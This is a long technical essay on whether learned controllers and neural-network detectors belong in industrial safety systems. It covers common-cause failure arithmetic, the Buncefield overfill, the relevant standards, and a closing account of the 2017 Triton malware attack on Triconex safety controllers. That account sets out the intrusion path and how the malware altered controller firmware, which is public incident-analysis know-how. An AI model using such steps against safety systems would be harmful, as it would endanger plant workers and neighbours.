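This is about once in 460 years, or five times as often. The trip's hardware is unchanged and its proof tests show nothing unusual. But its chance of failing after a controller failure is now 0.025, so a SIL 2 function gives only SIL 1 protection against this hazard.

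Better maintenance of the trip hardly helps. If technicians test it twice a year instead of once, its own PFD halves to 0.0025, but the frequency only falls from 0.0022 to 0.0020. Even a trip that never failed by itself would only lower the frequency to 0.0018, because the shared cause would still disable it.

The relief valve does much more. With a PFD of 0.01 and no dependence on the other two layers, it makes the event 100 times rarer:

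| Share of controller failures that also disable the trip | Overpressure events a year without the relief valve | Burst frequency with the relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00044 | once in 228,000 years |
| 0.6% | 0.00096 | once in 104,000 years |
| 2% | 0.0022 | once in 46,000 years |
| 10% | 0.0092 | once in 11,000 years |

The company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years. Even with the relief valve, the burst rate in the 2% case is about twice that target and five times what it would be with an independent trip. To meet the target with this equipment, the plant must keep the shared fraction below about 0.6%.

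The relief valve can only do this if it is independent too. It needs no transmitter, program or power supply, so a software fault that stops the controller and the trip does not affect it. However, crystals in the process fluid could disable all three. Suppose the whole 2% comes from crystals plugging the pressure connections of both the controller and the trip, and in one such case in ten they also block the relief valve. The vessel would then burst about once in 5,100 years.

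Engineers cannot tell from a single plant's experience whether 2% or 0.6% of controller failures also disable the trip. To show with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 2%, they would have to examine about 150 controller failures and find none that disabled the trip. At the assumed failure rate, this would take about 1,700 years. Pooling records from many plants would help, but learned controllers differ between plants and change with each retraining.

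Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance recommends a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through possible failures and check whether a single event could defeat more than one layer. If they find such an event, they can change the design, which is the preferred option in the guidance, or include the event in a fault tree and check whether the total risk is still acceptable.

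### What a learned controller can share with the trip

A shared component is the simplest case to calculate. The guidance adds the component's dangerous failure rate to the hazard rate from all other sources, because the trip does not protect against that failure. If the learned controller and the trip use the same feed valve, and that valve sticks open once in 200 years, the overpressure frequency without the relief valve rises roughly twelvefold, from 0.00044 to about 0.0054 a year.

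If the control and safety systems share a valve, then under the guidance the trip should override the controller. Designers usually do this with a solenoid valve that cuts off the air supply at the actuator, whatever position the controller commands. This protects against a wrong command from a neural network, but not against a valve that has seized.

Some forms of transmitter sharing can improve safety. If the trip has three transmitters, the plant can send their signals through isolators to the controller, which then uses the middle value. A single bad transmitter no longer misleads the controller, so the controller places fewer demands on the trip. The control system can also compare safety and control readings to detect a drifting instrument. However, a learned controller that takes all three signals as raw inputs may still react badly to one false reading, unless its designers have trained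 and tested it for that case.

A shared network can link the control and safety layers because a fault or a flood of data from the control side may delay messages between safety devices, and because both sides may depend on the same switches and power supplies. The 61508 Association lists "black channel" communication among the usual remedies. In this approach, the safety devices don't rely on the network to deliver messages correctly. They check whether messages are complete, in order and on time, and go to the safe state if they don't receive valid ones. When this works, a network fault interrupts production but doesn't disable the trip.

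A shared time source matters little to a trip that only compares a pressure with a limit. It matters more if a safety function uses time stamps to decide whether a reading is fresh, because a clock error could make old data look current to both the learned controller and the safety function. Internal timers in the safety devices avoid this.

Engineering tools can introduce the same mistake into two systems that are otherwise working correctly. Suppose both transmitters have a range of 0 to 200 bar, but the database that engineers use to configure the controller and the trip gives the upper end as 160 bar. The controller and the trip then both read 20% low. The controller holds the vessel at a true pressure of 100 bar while showing 80, and the trip does not act until the true pressure reaches 125 bar, well above the design limit of 110. Access controls on a shared workstation protect against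 accidental changes to the safety program, but they would not stop this error because it enters through a legitimate procedure. A proof test that applies real pressure to the transmitter would find it.

The hardest dependence to see is a shared model of the process. A team may train the control policy on a simulation and use the same simulation to choose the trip settings. Suppose the simulation predicts that pressure can rise by at most 1 bar a second. If the trip acts at 100 bar and the valve takes 5 seconds to close, the pressure should peak at 105 bar. But if the real pressure can rise by 3 bar a second under conditions that the simulation gets wrong, it will reach 115 bar by the time the valve closes.

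The controller is also most likely to make a mistake in those conditions, since it learned from the same simulation. The trip then closes its valve as designed, but too late. Its chance of failing to protect the vessel in this case is 1, although its PFD for random hardware failures is still 0.005. Separate cabling would not change this. The plant needs to derive the trip settings from something other than the simulation used to train the controller, such as laboratory data, measured plant responses or a calculation by another team.

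### An independent switch at Buncefield

The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005 is a good test of what the word "independent" guarantees, although it did not involve machine learning. The main official account of its causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British regulators that jointly enforce the rules on major accident hazards.

On the night of 10 December, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. A gauge measured the level and showed it on a screen in the control room. The tank also had what the site called an independent high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarm levels. The switch was supposed to close the incoming pipeline valves and sound its own alarm.

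At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge reading stopped rising although the tank was still filling. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used that reading, so none could sound. The switch did not respond either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, which the regulators attribute partly to the explosion happening early on a Sunday.

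The switch was both separate from the gauge and diverse. The gauge used a servo mechanism to follow the fuel surface, while the switch used a hanging weight, which the tank's floating deck would lift, moving a magnet that operated an electrical contact. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a high level, then returning it to the horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. If the lever dropped below the horizontal, the switch could not work. The lower position existed only for tanks that needed a low-level alarm and had no use on Tank 912.

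The supplier, TAV Engineering, had not explained this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without the padlock. After each periodic test, someone left the lever unsecured, either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

The usual formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD) is based on the assumption that a function works immediately after a test and becomes more likely to have failed as time passes. At Buncefield, testing the switch could leave it disabled. More frequent testing would have created more opportunities to disable it, and a record of successful tests did not show whether the switch would work afterwards.

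The gauge was in poor condition too, and had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in Motherwell, but nobody established the cause. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck because staff did not use the defect log consistently.

No single technical fault caused both failures, since the missing padlock did not make the gauge stick. The two devices were arguably independent in that narrow sense, but the same contractor supplied the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same management failed to question either. The plant's error therefore went beyond misjudging the reliability of each device. At a site where a gauge can stick 14 times in just over three months without a proper investigation, the high-level switch is much more likely to be in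 poor condition than at an average site, so the second layer is more likely to fail when the first does.

The COMAH Competent Authority also reports that the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, which was often inoperable, and that the switch's failures in turn made the site depend more on the gauge. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because he no longer trusted the gauging system. The previous year, the site had knowingly used Tank 912 for about three months without a working switch. A neighbouring tank ran without one for at least nine months.

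The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, set up by the government's health and safety commission, put a systematic assessment of the required safety integrity levels first in its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007). According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*, the board also called for automatic shut-off "fully independent of the tank gauging system" and wanted companies to operate, maintain and proof test that equipment to the British edition of IEC 61511. HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* credits a later group of regulators and industry with setting new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown in 2009.

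The depot's switch already largely met the demand for separate equipment. It fell short on maintenance and testing, which depended on several companies understanding what a padlock was for. After the accident, TAV added a pin to the design that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, with or without a padlock.

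## Why learned components are kept out of the safety function, and the case for admitting them

The people who installed and tested the Buncefield switch misunderstood it, even though it was a simple device. Such experience is one reason engineers in the process industries keep everything inside a SIF as simple as they can. A trained neural network is far from simple. People who want to admit learned components reply that simple devices can't detect some hazards.

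### What "non-learned" means

Engineers allow software in a trip, since programmable safety controllers run it. Saying that they keep out "artificial intelligence" is imprecise, because official definitions of AI disagree. TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists linear functions and "logical calculi" among its examples of AI models, even if an engineer has set their parameters by hand. That is broad enough to include ladder logic, a graphical language resembling a relay circuit in which engineers program many trips. The CISA guidance is similarly broad. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a paper from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), defines AI more narrowly as software that solves problems nobody specifically programmed it to solve, which excludes ladder logic.

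A component is non-learned if people have fixed its behaviour in a specification detailed enough for others to review and to test the component against. Relays, fixed electronics and a programmable controller that compares a pressure with a limit all meet this definition.

Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), shows what such a specification looks like. The top level states that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. The next level names the safety controller that runs the logic and the modules that read the pressure and command the valve. The most detailed level gives the tags of the transmitter and the valve, and the rack, card and channel to which each connects, so a reviewer can trace the requirement down to a terminal and back.

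Some results learned from data can pass the test. Suppose a team trains a simple model on plant records and finds that the safe pressure limit falls linearly as the temperature rises. Engineers can check that relationship against the vessel's design calculations and write it into the trip's specification. ISO/IEC accepts this route and applies the existing safety standards to the result, provided engineers can analyse the learned parameters and turn them into validated engineering knowledge. A neural network usually fails the test, even if nobody ever retrains it, because its parameters are too numerous and interdependent for a reviewer to connect them with a requirement.

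### The argument for exclusion

To claim a SIL for a function, a plant needs a complete specification, verification against it, knowledge of how the equipment fails, and repeatable proof tests. The argument for excluding learned components is that they have none of these in the ordinary sense, or have them only as statistics. Each part of this argument is open to some dispute.

The example vessel's trip must close the shut-off valve within 5 seconds if the pressure reaches 100 bar. This requirement defines what the trip should do at every pressure. A learned detector gets its task from examples, so its specification, as Lundteigen puts it, is implicit in the training data and vaguer than a conventional one. An engineer can write "detect any flame taller than half a metre within 5 seconds", but it is hard to specify which patterns of pixels are flames.

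The trip's specification is complete only with respect to pressure. The 100 bar limit may be wrong for some upsets, for example if it came from a faulty simulation. Such an error would be in one number, which a reviewer can question and recalculate, whereas the error in a training set may be the absence of a situation that nobody thought of.

The trip is also easier to verify. Its logic is one comparison, so a reviewer can read it, try a few pressures on either side of the limit, and be confident about the rest. Suppliers deliberately keep safety programs simple. Lundteigen notes that text-based safety programs for one of ABB's controllers may not use loops or parallel execution. A learned detector with 20 inputs, each with only ten distinguishable levels, has 10²⁰ possible input combinations. No test campaign covers more than a tiny part of them, and a reviewer can't tell from the parameters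 how the detector behaves in between. TR 5469 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*) lists the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift among the problems of verifying AI.

For some small neural networks, an engineer can use mathematical tools to prove that the output stays within certain bounds for every input in a given range. But the engineer has to state the property first, so the tools suit a requirement such as "never open the feed valve above 95 bar" much better than one such as "recognise a flame".

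Even conventional equipment varies in how well its failure modes are known. IEC 61508 distinguishes simple devices with well-known failure modes from complex ones whose failures are less predictable. Programmable controllers usually count as complex, and the standard admits them on stricter terms. Under one common way of meeting the standard, according to Lundteigen, a simple device may serve in a SIL 2 function without a backup if 75% of its failures are either safe or caught by diagnostics, but a complex device with the same percentage may serve alone only up to SIL 1.

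Supporters of learned components can reasonably cite this as a precedent, since the standard already allows for things that engineers don't fully understand. The precedent is limited, however, because those figures cover only hardware failures. They don't count the hazards a learned detector can miss, even when its hardware is working, because the input differs from anything in its training data.

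Learned components are also harder to proof-test. Technicians can test the trip by applying 100 bar to its transmitter and watching the valve close. They can also replay a recorded leak to a learned detector, and an unchanged model will normally give the same answer every time, so critics overstate their case when they call all learned components non-deterministic. But the replay shows only that the computer and the stored model still work, not that the model still fits the plant after a change of feedstock or a new camera. Testing that would require fresh examples of the hazard, and a well-run plant has very few.

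ISO/IEC objects more strongly to models that keep learning in service, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested and the original verification loses its value.

### Three hundred demands without a failure

Statistics can replace some of this missing knowledge. If a detector misses a fraction p of real demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The example vessel needs a trip with a PFD below 0.01. To claim this with 95% confidence, the plant needs enough failure-free tests that a detector with a PFD of exactly 0.01 would have passed them all with a probability of at most 5%:

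0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The plant therefore needs 299 demands without a miss. If the detector misses one, the number rises to 473. The effort grows in proportion to the claim:

| PFD to be shown | Failure-free demands needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 |

A real demand occurs at the vessel about once in ten years, so one plant would need about 3,000 years to collect 299 of them. A hundred plants with the same process and model could collect that many in 30 years, if nobody retrained the model in the meantime.

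In practice, engineers would have to simulate or stage the tests, which must then resemble real demands in kind and proportion. Suppose they stage 299 excursions, all caused by a feed valve that sticks open, and the detector catches every one. In service, one demand in twenty comes from a contaminated feed that starts an unwanted reaction, and the detector misses all of these. Its true PFD is at least 0.05, five times the limit. If the engineers had drawn their tests from the real mix of causes, the chance of including no contaminated feed in 299 tests would have been about one in five million.

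The tests also have to be independent of one another. Three hundred noisy copies of one recording are closer to one test than to 300. If the test cases come from the same simulator as the training data, the detector may pass because it has learned the simulator's mistakes.

Conventional trips avoid most of this work because their failures rarely depend on what caused the demand. A seized valve stays open whether the pressure rose because of a sticking controller or a contaminated feed. Engineers can therefore use failure rates from many plants. Even so, good records take time. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications before a device counts as proven by experience. A thousand units would need 3.4 years to reach that figure. Lundteigen also warns that a software upgrade can invalidate the data. If a supplier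 retrained a learned detector every three months, a thousand units would accumulate only about 2.2 million hours with each version.

The table is also somewhat encouraging for learned components. A plant can feasibly stage 29 varied, realistic leaks or excursions, and could use them to support a claim of risk reduction by a factor of 10. That is also the most that IEC 61511 allows for a protection layer in the ordinary control system.

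### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 governs the development of safety equipment, and IEC 61511 governs its use in process plants, so a supplier who wanted to sell a learned logic solver would have to deal with IEC 61508 first. Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which covers software, grades development techniques by SIL and lists artificial intelligence in a table of architecture techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the industrial chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 through SIL 4.

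The entry, headed "artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers software that uses AI to respond to faults, which is narrower than people often assume. The committee wrote it long before anyone proposed using a deep network as a flame detector. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains that it strongly advises against a technique, and that a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify doing so.

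Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The table entry alone wouldn't support that, but she has a better basis in the properties that Part 3 expects of all safety software, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. She argues that a learned component can hardly achieve these, partly because nobody can review its code in the usual way.

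Analog Devices quotes one passage from Part 7, the overview of techniques, that is more favorable to AI. According to that passage, AI can efficiently support supervisory actions in diverse channels of a system. This would support adding a learned monitor alongside a conventional trip more than replacing the trip with a learned component.

### Levels and classes in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does and how well engineers can show that it works, rather than ruling on whether AI is allowed. It proposes six usage levels to describe what the AI does. The right-hand column applies them to the example vessel.

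| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model in the safety controller that diagnoses a sticking valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the trip's program |
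| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The learned pressure controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it has no effect | A model on a separate computer that forecasts energy prices |

The learned pressure controller belongs in level C because it affects how often the trip has to act, which is the example ISO/IEC gives for that level.

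The other axis sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but extra methods can make up for what they lack. For class III, there are no known methods yet that would reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can contain technology from several classes. The program library that executes a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

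Existing standards suffice for class I at every level and for any class at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements that depend on the use. For class III at levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods in 2024. It permits models to keep learning in service only at level D.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that a learned controller may be opaque as long as an independent trip backs it up. If the controller is class III and belongs in level C, the scheme has no accepted way to justify it. A plant can reduce the conflict by limiting the controller's influence, for example by setting fixed bounds on its commands and assuming a pessimistic failure rate. Whether that would move the controller to level D is open to interpretation, since ISO/IEC requires "no impact" at that level. The scheme is only informative, and ISO/IEC presents it as an example,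 so none of this makes such a controller non-compliant with IEC 61511.

### The next edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the idea of classes. According to the summary of Part 1 in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the scope now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, under the name "software technology class". The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment applies to class I software, and to class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope clause for Part 3, on software, lists all three classes but doesn't settle how to treat classes II and III.

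These drafts may differ from the final text. Voting on the draft of Part 3 ended in May 2025, and IEC registered the final text for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the 2010 edition remains in force until then.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, lists the same three subjects as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The specification supplements existing functional safety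 standards. The series covers all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 (examples) of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue. A technical specification normally has to pass another vote after this stage. If the third edition of IEC 61508 came out before TS 22440 was complete, it would refer developers of class II software to unfinished requirements.

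Neither document would automatically change IEC 61511. Myklebust and colleagues left open which aspects of AI each of the two standards should cover. The division matters to a plant that trains its own detector, because the plant then acts as both supplier and user.

### Hazards that no single limit can detect

People want more than a fixed threshold because danger can depend on a combination of variables, such as temperature, time, feed and cooling in a batch reactor. A temperature of 90 °C may be normal near the end of a batch, when little unreacted material remains, but early in the batch it may mean that enough material has accumulated to start a runaway reaction. A trip at 95 °C would act too late in the early case, and a trip at 85 °C would stop every normal batch.

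For many such hazards, chemical engineers can write a formula. They can calculate how much unreacted material the reactor contains and how much heat it could release, and the safety system can trip on the result. The formula is more complicated than a pressure limit, but someone can review it and test it against laboratory data. ISO/IEC similarly says that engineers can show a model is compatible with functional safety where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs with the output, but that people often turn to AI precisely because no such relationship is available. A learned trip is therefore hardest to check for the hazards where the case for it is strongest, which are those for which nobody can write a formula.

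The case for admitting learned components is clearest for cameras. A point gas detector responds only to gas that reaches it, so wind can carry a leak past every detector on the site. A suitable infrared camera can show the gas cloud from a distance. Nobody has a useful formula for how a gas cloud or a small flame looks against steam, sunlight and moving people, but a trained network may learn to recognise it. Without such a network, a leak or fire may well go unnoticed until a worker happens to walk past.

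Suppose a site's gas detectors find 70 of every 100 leaks before they become dangerous, and a camera with a learned leak detector finds half of the other 30. The site now finds 85, even though nobody has proved that the camera reaches SIL 1. A rule against learned components would make the site more dangerous if it kept the camera out. Supporters of admitting learned components add that they should be compared with real safety systems, in which valves seize and people misunderstand padlocks. A learned detector that misses one leak in 50 is better than a conventional arrangement that misses one in ten.

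Against the first argument, the camera doesn't have to be part of a SIF to be useful. It can raise an alarm or trip the plant as an additional layer, with little or no credit. This use fits level C of TR 5469, which includes techniques that clearly add risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. The figure of one in 50 in the comparison with real equipment also needs evidence. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence takes 149 representative leaks without a miss.

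Plants credit an operator's response to an alarm, even though human operators have no complete specification, nobody can read their parameters, and they don't behave identically every time. Since neural networks are excluded for these same faults, the consistent approach is to credit both, up to the same risk reduction factor of 10.

False alarms limit what a camera should be allowed to do by itself. A detector that checks one image a second checks about 31.5 million a year. If it mistakes something else for a flame in one image per million, and each mistake trips the plant, it will cause about 32 spurious trips a year. Requiring several consecutive images to agree helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because a single cause of error, such as a low sun, can stay in the picture for minutes. Operators facing a spurious trip every eleven days will look for a way to switch the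 detector off.

How the designer connects the learned detector matters as much as its accuracy. If either the detector or the ordinary trip can close the valve, a missed detection leaves the ordinary trip intact. If the detector can veto trips it classifies as spurious, a wrong veto can block a trip the plant needed. A plant might want the veto because spurious trips cost money, but it would then need to justify the detector to the full SIL of the function.

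### A learned function with a supervisor and a backup

TR 5469 describes ways to place AI inside a safety function without relying on it completely. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarised them while the report was still a draft. The designer can provide a backup that contains no AI and switch to it when conditions become unsafe. This backup may simply stop the equipment. The designer can also limit the AI to actions known to be safe. If neither is possible, the remaining option is to compare or combine the outputs of several learned components.

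Myklebust and colleagues show these elements in one diagram of a safety instrumented function (SIF). A trained function receives the measurements and proposes an action. Limiting logic rejects any action outside a permitted range. A supervisor compares the output with a safe region and, if necessary, operates a switch to the backup.

At the example vessel, the trained function might reduce the feed at 95 bar just enough to stop the pressure from rising, avoiding a full shutdown. The limiting logic would let the function close the feed valve further but never open it. If the pressure still reached 100 bar, the supervisor would switch to the backup, which would close a separate shut-off valve.

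The backup in this example is the original trip. The safety claim depends on the 100-bar comparison and the shut-off valve, and the learned part mainly reduces lost production. The arrangement is sensible, but it is effectively a learned controller with an independent trip behind it, drawn as a single component.

The design is less helpful for the camera. A supervisor can check that the picture isn't black, frozen or out of focus, but it can't catch a flame the network misses unless it has another way to detect flames. It therefore gives good protection against a wrong action but little against a missed hazard. ISO/IEC acknowledges that a technical supervisor isn't always feasible, for instance where decisions are highly complex.

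The natural response is to use several learned detectors. Egawa and Mariani suggest having different teams build them, with different training data, labelling rules, sensors and computing hardware. If two detectors each missed 5% of leaks and their misses were independent, both would miss the same leak 0.25% of the time. If a tenth of each detector's misses came from a cause that affected both, the figure would be about 0.7%. Some overlap is almost certain because small flames in fog are difficult for any camera, but nobody has published a standard value for it. To show that the pair misses fewer than 1% of leaks, the plant still needs to test it on 299 representative leaks, each of which at least one detector must catch.

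The NTNU researchers add operational conditions to the design, separating the monitoring of the model from its supervision. The monitor looks for unusual inputs and declining performance and reports to a supervisor, who they think should be human to build trust. Another component retrains the model offline, and engineers test the new version before it replaces the old one. A person can reasonably take days or weeks to decide whether a model is still fit for use, but can't approve individual trips when the vessel allows only 10 seconds. ISO/IEC also cautions that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce risk enough and can introduce new risks.

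Their proposal extends the whole IEC 61511 lifecycle. Before training, the plant would write requirements for the learned part and analyse the hazards that AI introduces. After start-up, it would watch for changes in the incoming data and decide when to retrain. Retraining would send the work back to an earlier phase. The researchers note that existing functional safety standards don't cover these additional phases. The proposal is a concept and includes no failure data from an operating plant.

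The IET approaches the admission of learned components through the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) organises this argument around ten "pillars of assurance": hazard analysis, specification and architecture, data, machine learning, verification and validation, security, algorithmic behaviour, human factors, maintenance, and legal and ethical matters. It accepts that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, and that developers will need alternative arguments to fill the gap.

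British practice leaves room for learned components in the safety function, because a developer with no suitable standard to follow can argue from first principles. The IET advises precaution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large, as is the case for most high-pressure vessels. It also concedes that AI has no generally agreed norms for good safety practice. A developer arguing from first principles has to persuade a regulator without a recognised benchmark, while a competitor using a pressure switch can cite IEC 61511.

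### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't forbid learned safety components, but it treats many of them as high-risk, which brings legal duties. As Myklebust and colleagues summarise it, Annex III lists as high-risk those AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example it gives is a system for monitoring water pressure.

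A learned leak detector that shuts a valve at a gas compressor station would probably fall under this heading. The same detector at a chemical works would not, because chemical production isn't on the list. It could still count as high-risk under another part of the Act, which covers safety components of products such as pressure equipment if EU product law requires an outside body to assess them. A conventional trip in ladder logic should fall outside the Act, since its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

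The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no target for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and complying with it would not give a learned component any risk-reduction credit under IEC 61511.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Myklebust and colleagues envisage that TS 22440 could become the basis of a European standard that the EU officially recognises. A supplier could then follow that standard to show that it complies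 with the corresponding parts of the law.

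## The Triton attack on safety controllers in 2017

The failures discussed so far were accidents, but in 2017 intruders placed malware in the safety controllers of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The plant tripped twice, without physical damage. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the American industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes this as the first publicly known malware made to attack an SIS.

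The security company FireEye named the malware Triton, after the Triconex controllers it affected. Dragos called it TRISIS, and the US government called it HatMan. The attack involved no machine-learning component, but it matters for plants with learned controllers because those plants rely on the same kind of separate safety controllers that the intruders reached.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), compiled from public reports for the US Department of Energy, gives the fullest public timeline. Much of the remaining detail comes from a 2019 investigation that the energy news outlet E&E News based partly on anonymous sources. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on several details.

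### The plant and its controllers

Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News identify the target as Petro Rabigh, a refinery on the Red Sea coast. American prosecutors refer only to a foreign refinery, and the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy. The state oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical founded Petro Rabigh as a joint venture. It makes more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year, as well as petrol and kerosene.

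The Triconex safety controllers, supplied by the French company Schneider Electric, monitored systems for tasks such as burner management and sulphur recovery, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. A burner management system cuts off the fuel if a flame goes out, so that unburned gas doesn't collect in a hot furnace. Sulphur recovery units process highly toxic hydrogen sulphide. A failure of protection in either place could therefore cause an explosion or a poisonous release.

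Each controller has three main processors that run the same program and vote on the outputs in every cycle. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller treats that processor as faulty and takes it out of service. This protects against random faults, such as a memory error in one processor, but not against someone who loads the same harmful program into all three.

Engineers can load new logic from their workstation when the controller's physical key switch is in the "program" position, but the controller rejects changes when the switch is in the "run" position.

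### From the business network to the safety workstation

The intruders had entered the company's business network by May 2017. Idaho National Laboratory attributes this to a poorly configured firewall exposed to the internet. The intruders then stole administrators' passwords and used the company's remote access service, mostly outside working hours.

A firewall and a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, separated the business network from the plant network. The layout was apparently sound, but the buffer network was badly configured and the intruders got through it. Around 29 May, they used a historian, a server that stores plant data, to reach an engineering workstation belonging to the distributed control system, which was the plant's basic process control system (BPCS).

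From there, they could reach the SIS engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write and load the safety programs. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first signs of access to a safety workstation to about 23 May. On 29 May, the intruders installed a backdoor there so they could return.

Much of this activity looked like normal administration. The intruders used standard remote desktop tools and gave their main program the name of a genuine Triconex application. Even so, Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 traces that staff could in principle have noticed before the August shutdown, and considers 14 of them relatively easy to spot, including unusual remote logins. Its analysts, however, already knew what to look for.

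### What the malware did

CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), prepared with Schneider Electric, describes malware in two parts. The first part ran on a Windows computer and communicated with the controller. It loaded the second part into the controller as an ordinary safety program, which then altered the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory.

Once this had succeeded, an intruder on the safety network could read and change the controller's memory and run more programs on it, even if someone had since turned the key to the run position. A full restart of the controller would remove the changes.

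The malware therefore let the intruders interfere with the trip logic whenever they chose. In the example vessel, they could have raised the trip point from 100 bar to 200 bar, or stopped the logic from closing the shut-off valve. The pressure controller would have kept working normally, and the operators might have noticed nothing.

### The first trip, in June

On 2 June, the intruders loaded an early version of the malware. Within minutes, the affected controller detected a fault and tripped, which stopped the refinery for about a week.

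Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, then took it to their laboratory. According to E&E News, they found nothing very unusual. Idaho National Laboratory reports that they attributed the trip to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted without a thorough cybersecurity investigation.

The June shutdown looked like an ordinary spurious trip, so a hardware fault was the obvious explanation. The evidence may also have disappeared before the specialists could find it. If the June version of the malware altered only the controller's working memory, as the version CISA analysed did, disconnecting the controller would have erased the changes. The workstation would have been a better place to look because the backdoor was still there.

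The wrong diagnosis gave the intruders two more months in the network, during which they repeatedly tested their programs.

### The second trip and the discovery

On the evening of Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend, the plant tripped again. This time, six safety controllers started the shutdown. Control room engineers saw nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant.

The accounts differ on the sequence of events and the extent of the shutdown. E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems acted at 7:43 p.m. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the malware was activated at that time, but elsewhere writes that the intruders loaded it onto one controller at 7:43 p.m. and copied it to the others over several hours. The laboratory also describes a complete shutdown of the facility, whereas E&E News reports that only part of the complex stopped.

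The outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000. That estimate seems low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, even if only part of the complex was down.

After the second trip, engineers searched more widely and found unusual communication between the business network and the plant's workstations. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company. According to E&E News' sources, cybersecurity contractor Julian Gutmanis led that investigation. He later recalled that nobody could at first rule out an insider. His team found the Triton files along with a lot of other malware and decided to treat the whole organisation as compromised. Petro Rabigh then hired FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant took over the investigation.

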